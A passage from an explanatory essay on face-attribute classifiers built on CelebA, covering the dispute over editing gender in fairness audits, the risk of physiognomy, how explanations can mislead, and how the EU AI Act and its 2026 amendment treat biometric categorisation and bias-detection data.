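This is a reason to check whether other systems respond to attractiveness, but not to train a classifier whose purpose is to return "attractive". Denton and colleagues chose smile detection because they saw useful applications, such as picking the best picture from a series, and few harmful ones. They contrast it with tasks such as face recognition and gender classification, which can reinforce injustice even if errors are spread evenly across groups. A beauty score raises a similar question, because equal accuracy for women and men would not make it a reasonable basis for choosing employees. Attractive is a convenient target in research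 because its labels are split almost evenly, but that has no bearing on whether anyone should build a product that predicts it.

### The dispute over editing gender

Denton and colleagues balanced their data on the Male label and published error rates by it, but they declined to edit faces along it. They argue that the label treats gender as binary and as obvious from a face. In their view, reporting results in those terms condones the classification and harms people who fit neither category. They also warn that CelebA has what they call a Hollywood skew, so it shows a narrow range of gender expression. An edit along the Male direction would change whatever features accompany the label in that dataset, and publishing the edited faces could suggest that men and women should look that way. They do not think a careful discussion would remove this risk. They recommend editing traits that are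 mostly objective, such as facial hair and makeup.

Their paper also cites scholars who deny that changing someone's race or gender can serve as a causal test. Gender affects how people dress, pose and wear their hair, and how photographers light them. If an editor changes a woman into a man and keeps everything else the same, it is unclear which of these should stay the same. A beard avoids much of this difficulty because, although it is strongly associated with gender, having one doesn't make someone a man, and many men don't have one.

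Denton and colleagues object to the message that the edit would send, not to the quality of the labels. They did edit Young, even though annotators agree on it far less often than on Male.

Jung and colleagues edit a person's sex in images because they want to know whether a classifier gives the same answer when only sex changes, and nobody can photograph the same person as both male and female. They write "sex" instead of "gender" because "gender" can suggest a social identity. To decide what to change, they used a language model to compile 20 masculine and feminine features, then chose nine with guidance from experts on fairness. The nine include facial hair, the jawline, the brow ridge, skin texture and the fullness of the lips. They acknowledge that a binary label cannot fully represent such characteristics and ask other researchers to keep this in mind.

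Besides CelebA-CF, Jung and colleagues built a smaller set of pairs, LFW-CF, from another face dataset. An ordinary smile classifier changed its decision on 18.1% of those pairs, although changing the sex of a face should not affect whether it is smiling. When the researchers added edited pictures to the training data, the share fell to 12.2%. LFW-CF has only 144 pairs, so 18.1% is about 26 pairs. In a separate check, human judges found that the edits left other traits, including the smile, unchanged in 93.8% of cases, so an altered smile could explain some of the 26 changed decisions.

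Denton and colleagues' best reply is that replacing the word "gender" with "sex" does not solve the problem. The annotators who filtered the edits followed guidelines based on the list of features and rejected more than two thirds of the pairs in each dataset. This filter favours faces that match a fixed idea of how each sex looks, which is close to the narrow view Denton and colleagues wanted to avoid, though many of the rejected edits were presumably just poor images. Single-trait edits can also be more useful, because a developer who learns that changing sex makes a classifier detect smiles still has to find out why, whereas learning that adding lipstick has this effect gives them a place to start.

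The best defence of Jung and colleagues is that testing single traits can miss a combined effect. Suppose a classifier gives a face a 0.62 probability of smiling, and separate edits to the jaw, brow, lips and beard each lower this by 0.04. No single edit brings the output below the cut-off of 0.5, but all four together bring it to 0.46. An auditor who tested them one at a time would report no changed decisions. Denton and colleagues also edited gender to some extent. Their makeup direction sometimes removed a beard or changed the length of the hair, so some faces moved from a conventionally masculine look to a feminine one, although the edit was labelled Heavy Makeup. When researchers openly declare an edit to gender, readers at least know what to expect.

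The combined edit seems justified for measuring unequal treatment, since no collection of single-trait edits measures the same thing. Researchers who use it should list the features that changed and describe the result as a change in apparent sex. Single-trait edits are better for finding the cause, and the objection applies less to them. They can also produce combinations such as a beard with heavy makeup, which matter to people whose appearance fits neither category. Those people are missing from a dataset that keeps only edits that look convincingly male or female.

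### Reading character from faces

Physiognomy is judging people's character from their faces. Explaining an attractiveness classifier is not physiognomy in this sense, because makeup, nose shape and, at least in part, attractiveness are aspects of appearance. None of CelebA's forty attributes is a character trait. But the methods that explain a classifier for the Attractive label work equally well for a classifier of honesty or competence.

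Suppose a company trains a network on interviewers' ratings of how trustworthy applicants look, and an explanation of the network's output lists a smile, high cheekbones and the absence of a double chin. If the explanation is faithful, it describes what the network learned about the interviewers' impressions. Reading it as a description of honest people would be physiognomy. Attribute words make that mistake easier than a heat map would, because "trustworthy because of high cheekbones" already reads as a claim about a person.

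Such a classifier could learn from behaviour instead of impressions, for instance from records of who repaid a loan. If it then predicted repayment better than chance, the photographs would contain real information, but that information might not concern character or even the face. For example, borrowers with more money may have better cameras, newer clothes and more expensive haircuts.

Attribute explanations can undermine a claim about facial structure by showing that a prediction depends on a collar or a smile, but they can also lend the claim false support. CelebA's High Cheekbones label largely records smiling, although its name suggests bone structure. An explanation that linked the label to trustworthiness might have found only that people who smile make a better impression. CelebA also has no label for lighting or camera quality, so an explanation limited to its labels would have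 to attribute their influence to facial features.

Denton and colleagues distinguish harmful tasks from unbalanced errors, and that distinction applies here too. If an explanation reveals that an honesty classifier relies on smiles, a developer can reduce that reliance, but the classifier would still be judging honesty from a photograph.

### Measured and feared harms

Studies have measured unequal errors in face classifiers, such as the missed smiles described above and commercial gender classifiers' errors on dark-skinned women. These are faults of the classifiers, and attribute labels helped expose them. There is much less evidence that the explanations themselves cause the harms people fear.

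An incomplete explanation could reassure people who should remain suspicious of a classifier. Goldwasser and Hooker gave a harmless reason for leaving gender and age out of their vocabulary, and their explanation of Attractive listed makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows. A reviewer who saw only that list might conclude that the classifier relied on grooming. Bjøru and colleagues describe strategically restricting the scope of an explanation as a form of bias. Luss and colleagues asked survey participants how well they felt they understood a classifier, but a misleading explanation could also produce that feeling. They did not test whether anyone approved a bad system as a result.

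Another concern is that an explanation may name a proxy instead of the trait the classifier responds to. CelebA has no label for race. If a classifier gave lower scores to Black faces, an explanation limited to the forty attributes could only express this through labels such as Pale Skin, Big Lips or Big Nose. The list does include Young, but an explanation may still name gray hair when the classifier responds to age more generally. A company could then remove the effect of hair colour and announce that it had solved the problem, while older applicants with dyed hair continued to score badly. The technical evidence makes such substitution likely, since attributes often stand in for each other, but tests on celebrity photographs cannot show how often it has affected real decisions.

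Explanations could also help someone build a discriminatory product. An employer who wanted young-looking staff but could not filter by age might look up which permitted traits reproduce the same ranking. Or a developer might train a system to pass an audit without treating people more equally. Something similar has already happened in the laboratory, without bad intent. Jung and colleagues found that SenSeI, a method that trains a network to give similar answers to similar individuals, had a similar effect to counterfactual pairing. It reduced the share of blond-hair decisions that changed with the sex edit to 8.0%, which an auditor who looked only at the edited pairs would have recorded as an improvement, but it widened the gap between the sexes by about 5 percentage points.

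Auditors can help prevent this by using more than one measure and not telling developers in advance which pictures they will use. Publishing less about explanations would do little, since a developer can run the same tests in private.

### What EU law says about sorting faces

The European Union's AI Act regulates biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on biometric data such as facial features. The preamble to the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 16* page, lists sex, age, hair colour, eye colour and personality traits among the possible categories. Most of the Act's restrictions, however, do not cover categorisation by hair colour.

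Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, sex life, sexual orientation, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, stresses that the ban depends on what a system is meant to infer. It covers a system meant to detect someone's religion from facial features, but not one that sorts people by eye colour. Clothing and accessories are outside the definition of biometric categorisation. A separate ban, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers inferring emotions in workplaces and schools.

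The Act also has a category of high-risk systems, which it permits under conditions rather than bans. This category includes biometric categorisation that infers other characteristics protected by Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, under the draft, assigning an age or gender to a customer from facial features is not high-risk on this ground, because Article 9(1) does not cover age or gender.

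| What a system infers from a face | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life, sexual orientation | Banned if the system categorises individuals |
| Other characteristics protected by Article 9(1) of the GDPR, such as health | High-risk |
| Age or gender | Not banned; not high-risk as biometric categorisation, according to the draft guidelines |
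| Hair or eye colour | Not banned |
| Clothing, eyeglasses, hats and jewellery | Outside the definition of biometric categorisation |
| Emotions | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk |

Attractiveness appears in none of these lists. A system that sorts people by how attractive they look probably counts as biometric categorisation, but that alone would not make it banned or high-risk. The same seems to be true of personality. The preamble names personality traits as a possible category, but Article 5(1)(g) leaves them out of its list of forbidden inferences, so it bans inferring religion from a face but not honesty. Makeup is also hard to classify, since it is neither a physical characteristic nor clearly an accessory.

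How a system is used can change how the Act classifies it. Annex III lists areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and systems used there can be high-risk whatever they infer. A classifier that ranks job applicants by their photographs could fall into this category even if it responded only to hair colour. A shop's virtual mirror, however, may fall outside the definition of biometric categorisation, because the Act exempts features that are inseparable from another commercial service. FPF gives the example of filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own faces.

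The European Union changed these rules with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. It left the ban on biometric categorisation unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission reviewed the lists in May 2026, found no immediate need to change Annex III and considered it too early to assess the bans.

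The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps updated, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. That standard covers how companies manage quality.

### Labels for detecting bias

EU law is partly consistent with the argument that auditors need sensitive labels. The ban on biometric categorisation does not apply to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets. Developers of high-risk systems could already process specially protected data, such as data on race or health, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, extends this permission to the developers and users of other AI systems and to the users of high-risk ones. The amendment's preamble describes bias detection as a substantial public interest, but the extended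 permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

For a dataset like CelebA, the article matters most for race, which CelebA does not label. If age and gender fall outside Article 9(1), as the draft guidelines assume, the Young and Male labels do not need this special permission, though ordinary privacy law still applies. Adding a race label would need a legal basis of this kind, which has strict conditions. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough to correct the bias. It must not give other parties access to the protected data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

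Some of the technical findings about edited faces could help an auditor meet the condition on synthetic data. An auditor who wants to use real photographs with race labels could point out that generated faces sometimes gain earrings or beards when another trait changes, so tests on them may not measure the bias accurately. The condition on access would make it hard for a public benchmark with race labels to rely on Article 4a, because the purpose of such a benchmark is to let other people use the data.

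### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide on the website agentliability-eu.pages.dev, summarises this right. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, and the developer must supply the information needed to produce it. The right covers systems listed in Annex III, except those used as safety components in critical infrastructure. It can apply even when a person makes the final decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers fully automated decisions.

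The guide predates the 2026 amendment and gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The amendment did not change Article 86, but it postponed until December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk. So it is unclear whether someone rejected by a face-scoring system could use Article 86 before then.

Placing the duty on the user of a system also affects which methods are practical. A recruitment agency that rents a face classifier may be able to submit edited photographs and compare the outputs, but it usually cannot examine the network's activations. It would therefore need the developer's cooperation to use concept directions or other methods that work inside the network. If it used edited photographs instead, it would have to check that the editing had changed only the hair color before telling an applicant that gray hair had changed the classifier's output.
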